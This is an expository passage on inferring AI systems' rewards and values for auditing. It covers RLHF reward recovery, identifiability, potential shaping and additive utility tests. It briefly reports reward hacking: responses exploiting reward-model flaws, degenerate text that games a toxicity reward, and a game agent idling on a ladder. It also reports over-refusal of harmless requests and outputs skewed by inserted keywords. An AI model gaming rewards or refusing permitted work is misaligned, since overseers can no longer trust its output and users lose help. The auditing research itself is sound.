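This formula replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation with a smoothed version. In the first release example, with σ = 1, the assistant writes tests with probability 0.90, and the starting state has a value of 3.61 instead of 3.5. When each action has only one possible result and there is no discounting, multiplying the choice probabilities along a route gives the maximum-entropy formula exactly.

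The two fields interpret these choice probabilities differently. Economists assume that the decision maker always takes its best action, and that its choices look random because the economist cannot see the shocks. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning add a reward for entropy, so that the best policy is random. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why a person would care about the entropy of their policy. We cannot tell from behaviour alone which interpretation is right, since both give the same probabilities.

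Both fields also face the same computational difficulty. Every candidate reward function implies different *Q* values, so the auditor has to solve the decision problem again for each candidate. Rawat and Rust note that a grid with *N* points in each of *d* dimensions has *N*^*d* states, which quickly becomes too many as *d* grows.

### States, actions and demonstrations in text

A language model fits this framework in two ways. The action can be the next token, with the prompt and the text so far as the state, or it can be the whole response, with the prompt alone as the state. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole response as the action, which turns the problem into a single step. There is then no later state to plan for, so reward and value are the same. This suits an isolated reply, but it would not suit the software assistant, whose actions include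 running tests and merging code over several days.

The demonstrations are responses from a model that has gone through further training, and researchers usually compare them with responses from the same model before that training. A common form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model, fitted to people's comparisons of responses, scores each response, and the training raises the language model's average score. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the baseline. If *R* is the reward, π₀ the baseline and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy for a prompt *x* is

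π_E(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*R*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*).

This is the maximum-entropy formula with the baseline's probabilities as a starting point. Someone inferring rewards from human behaviour has to assume such a formula, but here it follows from the training objective if training got close to the optimum.

Under this formula, the recovered reward describes only the change from baseline to trained model, so it omits any tendency that the baseline already had and training left unchanged. The auditor also needs samples from the baseline, and many developers of proprietary models do not offer access to it.

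The remaining obstacle is *Z*(*x*), which sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, avoid the sum by turning the fit into a guessing task. Suppose one of two responses, *a* and *b*, came from the trained model and the other from the baseline. The probability of this pair is proportional to

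- π₀(*a*) π₀(*b*) exp(*R*(*a*)/β) / *Z* if the trained model wrote *a*;
- π₀(*a*) π₀(*b*) exp(*R*(*b*)/β) / *Z* if it wrote *b*.

The shared factors cancel, so the probability that the trained model wrote *a* is exp(*R*(*a*)/β) divided by the sum of exp(*R*(*a*)/β) and exp(*R*(*b*)/β), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. A record of which model wrote each response can therefore replace a record of preferences.

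### A comparison with known training rewards

Beigi and colleagues trained a baseline model, Llama-2-7B, separately on five publicly known reward models, so that they could compare each recovered reward with the one used in training. For each prompt, they used a set of five responses, one from the trained model and four from the baseline. They used about 50,000 such sets. The recovered reward function was a neural network with 98 million parameters.

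The rank correlations between recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of at least 0.89 in every case, which contradicts these results.) The two rewards ranked the same response higher in 84 to 88% of pairs. Between 89 and 93% of the responses in one reward's top tenth were also in the other's, and this overlap matters most for optimising the recovered reward.

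Beigi and colleagues then retrained the baseline on the recovered reward and compared the result with two methods that copy behaviour without producing a separate reward function. Imitation learning trains the baseline on the original trained model's responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour those responses over its own. GPT-4 judged the outputs against those of the original trained model, so a score of 50% means that it favoured neither overall.

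| Model | Score under the true reward | Win rate against the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Imitation learning | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Training on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Original trained model | 4.55 | 50.0% |

The recovered reward reproduced 94% of the gain in true reward, and DPO reproduced 99%. Beigi and colleagues wanted a separate reward function that they could inspect. They split its score into a sum of contributions from learned features and looked for features that were unusually active in responses known to exploit flaws in the reward model, such as padded answers. The combined contribution of these features ranked an exploitative response above an ordinary one 86 to 91% of the time, compared with 68 to 72% for the original reward score. Further training that penalised the suspect features cut refusals of harmless requests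 from 23.4% to 8.2%. The method needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of the fault, so it is better at locating known faults than at finding new ones.

This is strong evidence that the method can recover a training reward under favourable conditions. Each model had a single reward, and the training objective had the form that the method assumes. A commercial model usually goes through several kinds of training, so there may be no single true reward for an auditor to compare with the recovered one.

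### A comparison with labels and with retrained models

Bou and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula and a Bayesian fit to infer a linear reward. Its features were the averaged internal activations of a language model that stayed fixed during the fit. The experts were models of 70 million to 8 billion parameters, trained to continue prompts without toxic language. A toxicity classifier provided the training reward, so the true reward was known here too. Bou and colleagues do not report the correlation between the recovered reward and the classifier's scores, but they check the recovered reward against labels and against the behaviour of a retrained model.

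On pairs of continuations, the recovered reward identified the trained model's text 75.2% of the time for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. It separated toxic from non-toxic texts better, ranking a non-toxic text higher in 83% and 92% of cases. The accuracy on pairs may partly reflect something other than toxicity, because the baselines produced toxic text on at most about 26% of a set of high-risk prompts. If toxicity were the only clue and the choice on the other pairs were random, accuracy on such prompts would be about 63%. The extra accuracy could come from finer differences in toxicity or from incidental quirks in the trained model's style. On a second task, which tested helpfulness, accuracy on pairs was about 73% for both models.

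Bou and colleagues fitted the weights in five rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. The posterior narrowed every time, and they interpret this as a reduction in the ambiguity of the reward. There are two reasons to doubt that interpretation:

- With a linear reward and this likelihood, each comparison adds to the precision of the weights or leaves it unchanged. The best-fitting posterior of the kind they used therefore cannot widen, even if the true reward is not linear, so narrowing is no test of the form.
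- Their approximation treats the weights as independent. In the two-route example, this would shrink the standard deviation of the weight for a day from about 0.8 to about 0.4, because the approximation cannot represent combinations of weights that the data leave open.

They also report a far narrower posterior after five rounds than after one, with similar accuracy. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive together or in batches, so the difference must come from extra data or from the approximation.

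Retraining on the inferred reward provides better evidence. When Bou and colleagues trained the baseline model on the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it produced fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. The first-round reward ranked many existing texts correctly, but it failed when a model was trained to maximise it.

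Bou and colleagues also used the width of the posterior to try to detect outputs affected by irrelevant keywords they had inserted into some prompts. Ranking outputs by the uncertainty of the reward placed an affected output above a clean one 86 to 88% of the time, compared with 55 to 58% for the toxicity score alone. Even an overconfident posterior can thus help an auditor spot inputs unlike those used in the fit.

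### A comparison with behaviour alone

For most deployed models, the auditor does not know the training reward. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, work under this condition with a model that psychologists built for polite speech. A speaker has tasted a friend's cake and privately rates it from one to five stars. The language model picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "good" or "not amazing". The fitted utility of an utterance is

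*U* = ω_inf *U*_inf + ω_soc *U*_soc + ω_pre *U*_pre.

The first term is higher when a listener could work out the true rating from the utterance, and the second when the listener would infer a good rating. The third is higher when the speaker seems to have a particular balance between honesty and kindness, φ, where 1 is fully informative and 0 is fully kind. The probability of an utterance rises with *U* according to the softmax rule. Murthy and colleagues also asked each model which phrases truthfully describe which ratings. These answers help separate what a model believes from what it values, as do the reported probabilities of illness in the medical study.

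They fitted the weights to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and tested them on held-out scenarios. The mean squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. Random weights are a weak baseline because they use the same three terms. The lower error shows that the fitted weights carry information about the choices, but not that a weighted sum of these three terms is the right form.

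A more informative check gave the models instructions with known aims. φ rose when a system prompt told them to give accurate feedback instead of making someone feel good, and fell sharply when the prompt reversed these priorities. People given similar goals shifted in the same directions, though less strongly. The fit can therefore detect a change in priorities that the auditor already knows about.

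Models with a small reasoning budget had a φ about 0.23 higher than models without reasoning, but the two groups contained different models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example), so reasoning may not be the cause. Murthy and colleagues also followed two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, through further training with two feedback datasets and two training methods. Most of the change in the weights occurred in the first quarter of training, and the starting model appeared to matter more than the dataset or the method. Half of these runs used a known reward model, so Murthy and colleagues could have compared the weights directly with the training reward, but they compared them with the stated aims of the datasets instead.

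### Rewards written as code

All these fits use either a fixed set of features or terms, or a neural network that is hard to read. Sapora and colleagues avoid both by having a language model write the reward function as a Python program. The search starts with several candidate programs and scores each on how well it separates states in the expert's runs from states in other runs. The language model then revises the better programs, using the states they scored badly. A program can contain conditions, so unlike a weighted sum, it could favour less delay only when test coverage is adequate.

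Sapora and colleagues tested the method on maze tasks with instructions such as opening a door of a given colour. They trained new agents on the recovered programs and compared them with agents trained on the true reward and agents trained with GAIL, an imitation method. When one reward function had to cover many tasks, agents trained on the recovered program succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for GAIL. GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per task, while recovering the programs took only eight.

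Part of this efficiency probably comes from what the language model learned in training about how such tasks usually work. That could mislead an auditor, because the program may describe a goal typical of such tasks instead of the one the system pursues. Sapora and colleagues included some new mazes not found in public code collections. On one, which required opening a matching door, agents trained on the recovered program succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. The paper reports that the recovered programs still separated expert states from other states perfectly on every maze task, so checking the programs only against expert and non-expert labels would have missed the failure.

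## What behaviour leaves undetermined

More demonstrations might not have prevented the failure on the matching-door maze, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour. A reward is *partially identifiable* when behaviour rules out some candidates but leaves more than one. To see which candidates would remain even with unlimited data, suppose that the auditor knows the assistant's policy exactly.

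### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, and replace the reward *R* for a step from *s* to *s*′ with

*R*′ = *R* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Ng, Harada and Russell described this change, *potential shaping*, in 1999. It adds the discounted potential of the state that the system enters and subtracts the potential of the state that it leaves. Along a sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the return changes by

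[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on along the sequence. Only −Φ(s₀) remains if the sequence ends in a state with potential zero, or if it goes on forever with bounded potentials and γ below 1. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, and the order of the policies stays the same.

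Suppose a system moves along a chain from s₀ to s₁ and then to a goal, with γ = 0.9. The potential Φ(s₁) is 10, and the other potentials are zero.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| s₁ to goal | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −9 |
| Return from s₀ | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 |

The shaped reward is misleading when read one step at a time, because it suggests that the system loves reaching s₁ and hates reaching the goal. If the system could also quit at s₁ for a reward of 0, shaping would turn that 0 into −10, and going on to the goal at −9 would still be better. Shaping lowers the *Q* value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it does not affect softmax choice probabilities either.

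The same thing can happen with the release assistant, which earned −1 for writing tests and 5 for shipping the next day, or 4 for shipping at once and −3 the next day. If tested code has a potential of 5 and code shipped without tests has a potential of −3, the first day's rewards become 3.5 for writing tests and 1.3 for shipping at once, and the second day's rewards become zero. An auditor who sees the assistant write tests cannot tell whether it dislikes the work (−1) or enjoys it (3.5).

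When an action has uncertain results, the rewards for those results can also change without affecting behaviour, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. Suppose that when an assistant merges code, the code passes a final check with probability 0.8. A reward of 1.25 for passing and 0 for failing gives an expected reward of 1, and so does a reward of 0 for passing and 5 for failing. While the probability stays at 0.8, we cannot tell from the assistant's choices whether it favours passing or failing.

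*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that these two changes account for all the ambiguity if the system follows the softmax rule and the auditor knows the noise level, the discount factor and the *dynamics* (the probabilities of moving between states). The remaining candidate reward functions all rank every policy in that environment the same way. Behaviour without noise reveals less. If the assistant always chooses the five-day plan when offered all three, the auditor learns which plan it likes best but not how it ranks the other two.

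### Separating reward from planning

These results assume that the auditor knows how the system turns rewards into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) drops this assumption. The paper is about people, but most of its argument applies to any policy. It describes a chooser as a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the chooser's skill and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the policy π if *p*(*R*) = π.

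Here are four pairs that fit an assistant that writes tests and then ships:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Choose the highest return | The rewards in the release example |
| Choose the lowest return | The same rewards with their signs reversed |
| Choose the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the assistant does, 0 for anything else |
| Ignore the reward and follow a fixed rule | 0 everywhere |

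The argument has five steps:

1. The observer has only the policy to go on. Someone who already knows the policy perfectly learns nothing more by watching.
2. Every reward function fits the policy under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. The policy alone therefore excludes no reward at all.
3. An observer might prefer the simplest pair, where simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes it. But any pair that fits can generate the policy by applying *p* to *R*, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last two pairs in the table take only a few extra instructions to build from the policy, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.
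4. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back gives the same policy and adds almost nothing to the program. Simplicity therefore cannot tell a reward from its opposite.
5. A pair that people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the policy. It has to specify how strong each bias is, and people's judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of questions.

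Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about the planner or the reward, and that observation cannot supply them. Acting on the inferred reward without such assumptions is risky. Whatever policy a helper follows, its shortfall is at least half the largest possible under some reward that fits the behaviour.

The claims about simplicity hold only for reasonable programming languages, since someone could invent a language in which the intended pair has a very short description. The last step is a conjecture, supported by evidence about people. It could fail if the shortest description of a policy were the planner and reward that produced it. The intended pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, but so would its sign-reversed version, so we still could not use simplicity to choose between those two.

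Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem may still be solvable. People often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational, so they must share some assumptions, and modest ones may be enough. For example, the auditor could assume the assistant does better than chance at getting what it favours. This rules out the reversed reward and the zero reward, but not a reward for doing whatever the assistant does. Requiring the reward to depend only on delay and bug reports would exclude most rewards of that kind.

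The auditor can also study the planner separately, by giving the assistant tasks with known goals and recording its mistakes. The auditor must then assume that the assistant makes the same mistakes when it pursues its own aims. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties.

### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

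An auditor who assumes a planner may still get some of its details wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the resulting error as a distance between two rewards, from 0 if they rank all policies the same way to 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The table shows what an auditor who uses the softmax model can guarantee with unlimited data. The last row comes from Skalse and Abate's longer paper.

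| What the auditor gets wrong | What the auditor can still guarantee |
|---|---|
| The noise level, by any amount | The correct ranking of all policies |
| The discount factor, by any amount | No distance below 0.5 |
| The dynamics, by any amount | No distance below 0.5 |
| The observed policy, by any small amount | No distance below 1 |
| The pattern of the noise, if the system still takes its best actions most often | The correct best policies, but not the ranking of the rest |

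Skalse and Abate consider a distance of 0.5 very large. The result for the discount factor is surprising because the error can be tiny. The chain shows how such an error can change which action is better. Suppose the system can also stay at s₀ for a reward of 0, and raise the potential of s₁ to 1,000. The shaped rewards for the two steps are then 900 and −999. With γ = 0.9, the return is 900 − 899.1 = 0.9, so moving on is still better than staying. With γ = 0.91, it is 900 − 909.09 = −9.09, so staying is better.

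Suppose two systems both have a discount factor of 0.9. The first has rewards of 0 and 1, and the second has rewards of 900 and −999. They behave identically, so an auditor who wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.91 has to attribute the same reward to both. But at 0.91 the first system's rewards favour moving on and the second's favour staying, so the attributed reward must be wrong about at least one of them. A larger potential has the same effect when the error in the discount factor is smaller.

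Errors in the observed policy are most likely to reverse the inferred preference when the system is close to indifferent. The softmax rule gives the careful route a probability of 50.25% if its return is 0.01 higher than the fast route's, and 49.75% if it is 0.01 lower. The auditor would need about 160,000 choices to put either figure two standard errors away from 50%. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size does not solve this, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of shaping.

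These are worst-case results, so they rule out a guarantee of good inference without showing that a typical inference is bad. A system with rewards of 900 and −999 for adjacent steps may be very unlikely, and excluding such rewards could restore some guarantees, provided the true reward is not excluded. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. These findings are a reason to estimate the discount factor and the dynamics carefully, and to repeat the fit with slightly different values.

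### Mistaking a means for an end

Many methods fit a reward to choices between short stretches of behaviour, an approach that Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017. These methods assume that a choice depends only on the rewards within the two stretches. This assumption is wrong when the chooser looks ahead, because the choice then also depends on where each stretch ends. For example, a chess player may prefer a sequence of moves that captures the queen only because it makes winning more likely.

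Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, work out what happens when a method infers reward from choices without a term for value. Suppose the chooser compares two single steps from the same state. The starting state's reward is the same for both, so it cancels, and the choice depends on the difference in value between the two end states. The method fits this difference as a difference in reward. If such comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant.

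Utilities fitted to a language model's choices between outcomes can be misread in the same way. For example, GPT-4o's choice of $10,000 over a car does not show that it values money for its own sake.

Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show that even a small share of value in the fitted reward can lead to the worst possible outcome. In a version of their example, the release assistant now aims for the highest average reward per day. It waits 50 days on average for a project (reward 0 per day), tests the code for a day (−1), ships it the next day (20) and then waits again. It could also keep testing forever. Shipping every project earns 19 in 52 days on average, or 0.37 a day.

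The testing state has a value about 18 higher than waiting, because shipping comes next. Suppose the fitted reward is nine-tenths true reward and one-tenth value, with waiting still at zero. The fitted reward is then −0.9 + 1.83 = 0.93 for testing and about 20 for shipping. Under this reward, testing forever averages 0.93 a day, while shipping every project averages 0.40. A system trained on it would never ship, and its true average reward would be −1 a day, the lowest possible.

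In the example, the system can visit the most rewarding state only rarely, and it can stay for any length of time in a state that is valuable but unrewarding. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward in 2018 had a similar problem in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

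Potential shaping also rewards a system for reaching valuable states, but it is harmless because it penalises the system for leaving them. A system that stayed at s₁ in the first version of the chain would gain 0.9 × 10 and lose 10 at every step, so it would have no reason to stay there. A reward function built by mistaking value for reward has no such penalty.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) correct the error by fitting two functions at once, one for the reward at each step and one for the value that the chooser attaches to the state where a stretch ends. The value function can reflect false beliefs without distorting the reward. They simulated two choosers who both wanted a robot to reach one corner of a grid, but one wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from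 both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1.

Comparing only stretches that end in the same state cancels the value terms, which sped up learning. The simulated choosers followed exactly the choice model that the method assumes, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work on a real system. An auditor can still use the same design with the software assistant by asking it to compare work logs that end with the code in the same state.

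### Observations that narrow the set

Changing the environment can separate rewards that fit behaviour equally well in the original one. If the team announces that the project will end after the first day, an assistant with rewards of −1 for testing and 4 for shipping will ship, but one with rewards of 3.5 for testing and 1.3 for shipping will still write tests. The auditor can also separate the two rewards for merging by lowering the probability of passing the check to 0.5. Merging then averages 0.63 under the reward that favours passing and 2.5 under the one that favours failing. If waiting gives a reward of 0.9, the assistant would wait under the first reward and merge under the second.

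These tests work only if the assistant notices the change and believes it. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who sees optimal behaviour under all possible dynamics can determine everything about the reward except its zero and unit. No auditor can run that many tests, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found in 2021 that combining behaviour from several environments also reduces the ambiguity.

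To separate the reward from the planner, the auditor needs evidence about how the system plans. Observing behaviour in more environments is not enough, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce any behaviour in all of them. For a language model trained with RLHF, the training objective provides some evidence about planning, as long as training got close to the objective's optimum. Assuming a form for the reward also narrows the set of rewards that fit the behaviour, but the assumption has to be true. An additive form can sometimes determine the reward except for its zero and unit.

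### Using the function despite the ambiguity

An auditor can use a fitted reward for some purposes without resolving the ambiguity. The table shows what Skalse and Abate's results imply for such a reward, assuming that the behavioural model is correct.

| Use | Auditor knows all the best actions in every state | Auditor knows the softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour in the same environment | Yes | Yes |
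| Find the best policy there | Yes | Yes |
| Rank the other policies there | No | Yes |
| Choose a policy for different dynamics or discounting | No | No |
| Say whether the system likes a particular step | No | No |

For the uses marked "No", most methods pick one reward from the set and treat it as the true one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping the whole set. The auditor defines a loss for the intended use, then chooses the option whose largest loss over the set is smallest. That smallest worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the data are for this use, since data that are enough for one use can be useless for another.

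For the two release routes in the previous section, weights of 0.21 for a day and −0.32 for a bug report fit the observed runs as well as weights of −0.50 and −0.80. If the auditor considers only these two candidates, choosing between the routes carries no risk, because the careful route scores about 1.4 higher than the fast one under both.

Suppose the choice is between the careful route, with three days and one bug report, and a new route with five days and one bug report. Under the first candidate, the new route is better by 2 × 0.21 = 0.42. Under the second, it is worse by 1.00. If the auditor has to pick one route outright, the robust choice is the careful route, because it risks a loss of 0.42 and the new one risks 1.00. An auditor using a method that happened to pick the first candidate would choose the new route with no warning of the possible loss.

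The possible loss depends on which rewards the auditor allows in the set. The runs determine only the gap between the two original routes, so the possible loss has no upper bound unless the weights are limited. If a loss of 0.42 is too much, the auditor needs to see the assistant choose between routes that differ only in the number of days, because repeating the original choice will not help.

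## Additive and separable forms, and the choices that refute them

The weights for days and bug reports in the two-route example depend on the assumption that a route's value is the sum of one term per feature. Three or four carefully selected choices can show that such an assumption is false.

### What an additive form saves

Suppose each release plan has five attributes (delay, test coverage, cost, documentation and number of reviewers), each with four levels, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible plans. The auditor could give each plan its own utility, as Mazeika and colleagues did with their 500 outcomes. Their formula for the number of pairs, 2*N* log₂ *N*, then gives 20,480 pairs. At 20 answers per pair, the assistant would have to answer about 410,000 questions.

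With an additive form, the value of a plan is

*V* = *v*₁(delay) + *v*₂(coverage) + *v*₃(cost) + *v*₄(documentation) + *v*₅(reviewers),

and the auditor needs one number for each level of each attribute. Setting the worst level of every attribute to zero leaves 5 × 3 = 15 free numbers.

Unlike utilities fitted to each outcome separately, an additive function gives a value to plans the auditor never asked about, as long as each of their levels appeared in some question. It also determines how much delay a gain in coverage is worth, whatever the rest of the plan looks like. That is useful if true, but in many sensible preferences this trade-off depends on the rest of the plan.

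### Separable, additive and multiplicative forms

Separability is the weakest of the three forms. An attribute is separable if the preference order of its levels stays the same whatever levels the other attributes have. If delay is separable and the assistant prefers two days to five at 60% coverage, it also prefers two days to five at 95%.

A group of attributes can be separable too. Echenique (2014), in *Testing for Separability Is Hard*, writes this form as *v*(*u*(*z*), *o*), where *z* stands for the attributes in the group and *o* for the rest. The function *u* reduces the group to a single score, and *v* combines that score with *o*. For example, *u* could turn coverage and the number of reviewers into a quality score, which *v* then weighs against delay and cost. The delay can then affect how much quality matters as a whole, but not how the assistant trades coverage against the number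 of reviewers.

Definitions of separability differ in how they treat ties. *Conjoint axiomatization of the Choquet integral for heterogeneous product sets* (Timonin, 2018) uses a version in which a preference between two levels of an attribute may become indifference when the other attributes change, but may not reverse. An assistant that prefers less delay when coverage is adequate, and is indifferent to delay otherwise, satisfies this version. No additive form can represent its preferences, so an auditor testing additivity needs a stricter version, in which ties must also remain ties. Here *independence* means this stricter version, applied to every attribute.

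The additive form is a stronger assumption than separability. When value is coverage minus a fixed penalty per day, both terms are linear. In general, the terms of an additive form can have any shape, so the rise from 60% to 80% coverage may be worth more per percentage point than the rise from 80% to 95%.

In the multiplicative form, value is a product such as *f*(*x*) × *g*(*y*). If all the factors are positive, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and keeps the outcomes in the same order. Choices between sure outcomes therefore cannot distinguish a positive product from a sum. Luce and Narens (1983) observe that classical physics uses the product by convention, although the sum of logarithms would be equally satisfactory.

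Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum only if every factor is positive. Suppose the assistant multiplies a plan's value by zero if the release would break the law. It is then indifferent to the delay of an illegal release but not to the delay of a legal one, so independence fails and no additive form exists.

### When an additive form exists

Debreu (1959), in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory*, and, independently, Luce and Tukey in 1964 worked out which preferences have an additive form. Debreu's theorem for three or more attributes applies when four conditions hold:

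- The preferences are complete and transitive.
- The attributes vary continuously, and so do the preferences, meaning that a tiny change to a plan never causes a jump in how good it is.
- At least three of the attributes matter to the system.
- Every group of attributes is separable from the rest.

With only two attributes, separability is not enough for an additive form. The preferences must also satisfy *double cancellation*, a condition on three choices. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) notes that double cancellation, like separability, is necessary for any additive form, even without further assumptions. Debreu based his proof on a geometrical result about three families of parallel lines, which Thomsen first proved under stronger assumptions.

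Luce and Tukey replaced continuity with two algebraic conditions, which Timonin states in their modern form:

- *Restricted solvability.* Suppose the assistant prefers a five-day plan with 95% coverage to the two-day plan with 60%, and prefers the two-day plan to a five-day plan with 60%. Then some coverage between 60% and 95% makes the five-day plan exactly as good as the two-day plan.
- *The Archimedean condition.* Take a fixed saving in delay and find a series of coverage levels, each just far enough above the last to be worth that saving. Only finitely many such steps fit between any two levels of coverage, so no difference is infinitely large compared with another.

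Together, these conditions rule out an assistant that would refuse even the smallest loss of coverage, however much time it would save. *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (Wakker, 1988) argues that the algebraic approach is preferable to Debreu's topological one.

No finite set of choices can test these two conditions directly, but an auditor can test double cancellation. Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, report a computer-checked proof that, with two attributes, double cancellation does not follow from transitive and complete preferences, restricted solvability, the Archimedean condition and a condition on consistent trade-offs.

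The theorems also establish how unique the function is. Any two additive representations of the same preferences differ only by a positive multiple, common to all the terms, and a separate constant for each term:

*v*ᵢ′ = α*v*ᵢ + βᵢ, with α > 0.

Trade-offs between attributes give the auditor an interval scale from choices between sure outcomes, without any assumption about noise. The auditor can use this scale to compare changes in different attributes, and could conclude, for example, that raising coverage from 60% to 80% is worth twice as much as cutting the delay from five days to two. The auditor can't conclude that a plan is better on coverage than on delay because, as Timonin points out, the zero of each term can be shifted independently.

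### Three choices that refute the form

Each of the three release plans in the running example has its own delay and its own coverage. Combining every delay with every coverage gives nine plans. Suppose the auditor has the assistant choose between all 36 pairs, and the choices produce this ranking, in which 9 is the best plan:

| | 10 days | 5 days | 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% coverage | 1 | 2 | 5 |
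| 80% coverage | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 95% coverage | 4 | 8 | 9 |

The auditor starts with independence because it is the easiest condition to check. Under an additive form with terms *f* for coverage and *g* for delay, the comparison between two plans with the same delay depends only on *f*, since *g* is the same for both. The coverage levels must therefore be in the same order in every column, and the delays must be in the same order in every row. The ranks increase down each column and along each row, so independence holds.

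The next test is double cancellation. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be levels of one attribute, and *x*, *y* and *z* levels of the other. The condition is that if the assistant likes (*b*, *x*) at least as well as (*a*, *y*), and (*c*, *y*) at least as well as (*b*, *z*), then it must like (*c*, *x*) at least as well as (*a*, *z*). Under an additive form, the two premises are

*f*(*b*) + *g*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*a*) + *g*(*y*),

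*f*(*c*) + *g*(*y*) ≥ *f*(*b*) + *g*(*z*).

Adding them and cancelling *f*(*b*) and *g*(*y*), which appear on both sides, gives *f*(*c*) + *g*(*x*) ≥ *f*(*a*) + *g*(*z*). This completes the proof.

The assistant violates the condition:

1. It prefers 80% in ten days to 60% in five days (rank 3 against 2). The rise from 60% to 80% is therefore worth more than the cut from ten days to five.
2. It prefers 95% in five days to 80% in two days (8 against 7). The rise from 80% to 95% is therefore worth more than the cut from five days to two.
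3. The whole rise from 60% to 95% should then be worth more than the whole cut from ten days to two. But the assistant prefers 60% in two days to 95% in ten days (5 against 4), as it did when the auditor first offered it three plans.

This argument holds for any *f* and *g*, so the three choices refute every additive form. They also refute every product of positive factors, since the logarithm of such a product is a sum that ranks the options in the same order.

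### An additive function that is nearly right

An auditor who fitted an additive function to these choices and looked only at its accuracy would probably accept it. Suppose the coverage levels get values of 0, 3.5 and 5, and the delays get values of 0, 3 and 4, both from worst to best. The sums are:

| | 10 days (0) | 5 days (3) | 2 days (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% coverage (0) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 80% coverage (3.5) | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
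| 95% coverage (5) | 5 | 8 | 9 |

These sums predict 35 of the 36 choices, or 97%. No additive function can do better, because every additive function mispredicts at least one of the three contradictory choices.

In 27 of the 36 pairs, one plan is at least as good as the other on both attributes, so any function that favours coverage and speed predicts the choice correctly. The other nine pairs involve a trade-off, and the additive function predicts eight of those choices correctly. Reporting accuracy on trade-off pairs separately would better show how well the function fits.

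The fitted function gets one pair wrong, and that pair is the largest trade-off in the grid, between the lowest coverage with the shortest delay and the highest coverage with the longest delay. The function therefore gives the wrong answer if the team wants to know whether the assistant would rather release a poorly tested version quickly or wait for a thoroughly tested one.

Such violations can come from ordinary preferences. Suppose an assistant scores a release for its tests (*x*) and its documentation (*y*), and values it at *x* + *y* plus the lower of the two scores, because it prefers releases without a weak spot. A higher score on either is always better, so independence holds. The assistant prefers scores of (2, 6), worth 10, to (0, 9), worth 9. It also prefers (10, 9), worth 28, to (2, 23), worth 27. By double cancellation it should then prefer (10, 6) to (0, 23), but it values them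 at 22 and 23, so it prefers (0, 23).

Apart from its scale, this function is a simple case of the *Choquet integral*, which Timonin studies as an alternative to the additive form. It allows attributes to interact, but the auditor has to be able to compare the levels of different attributes, which an additive form does not require.

### Longer conditions and a linear program

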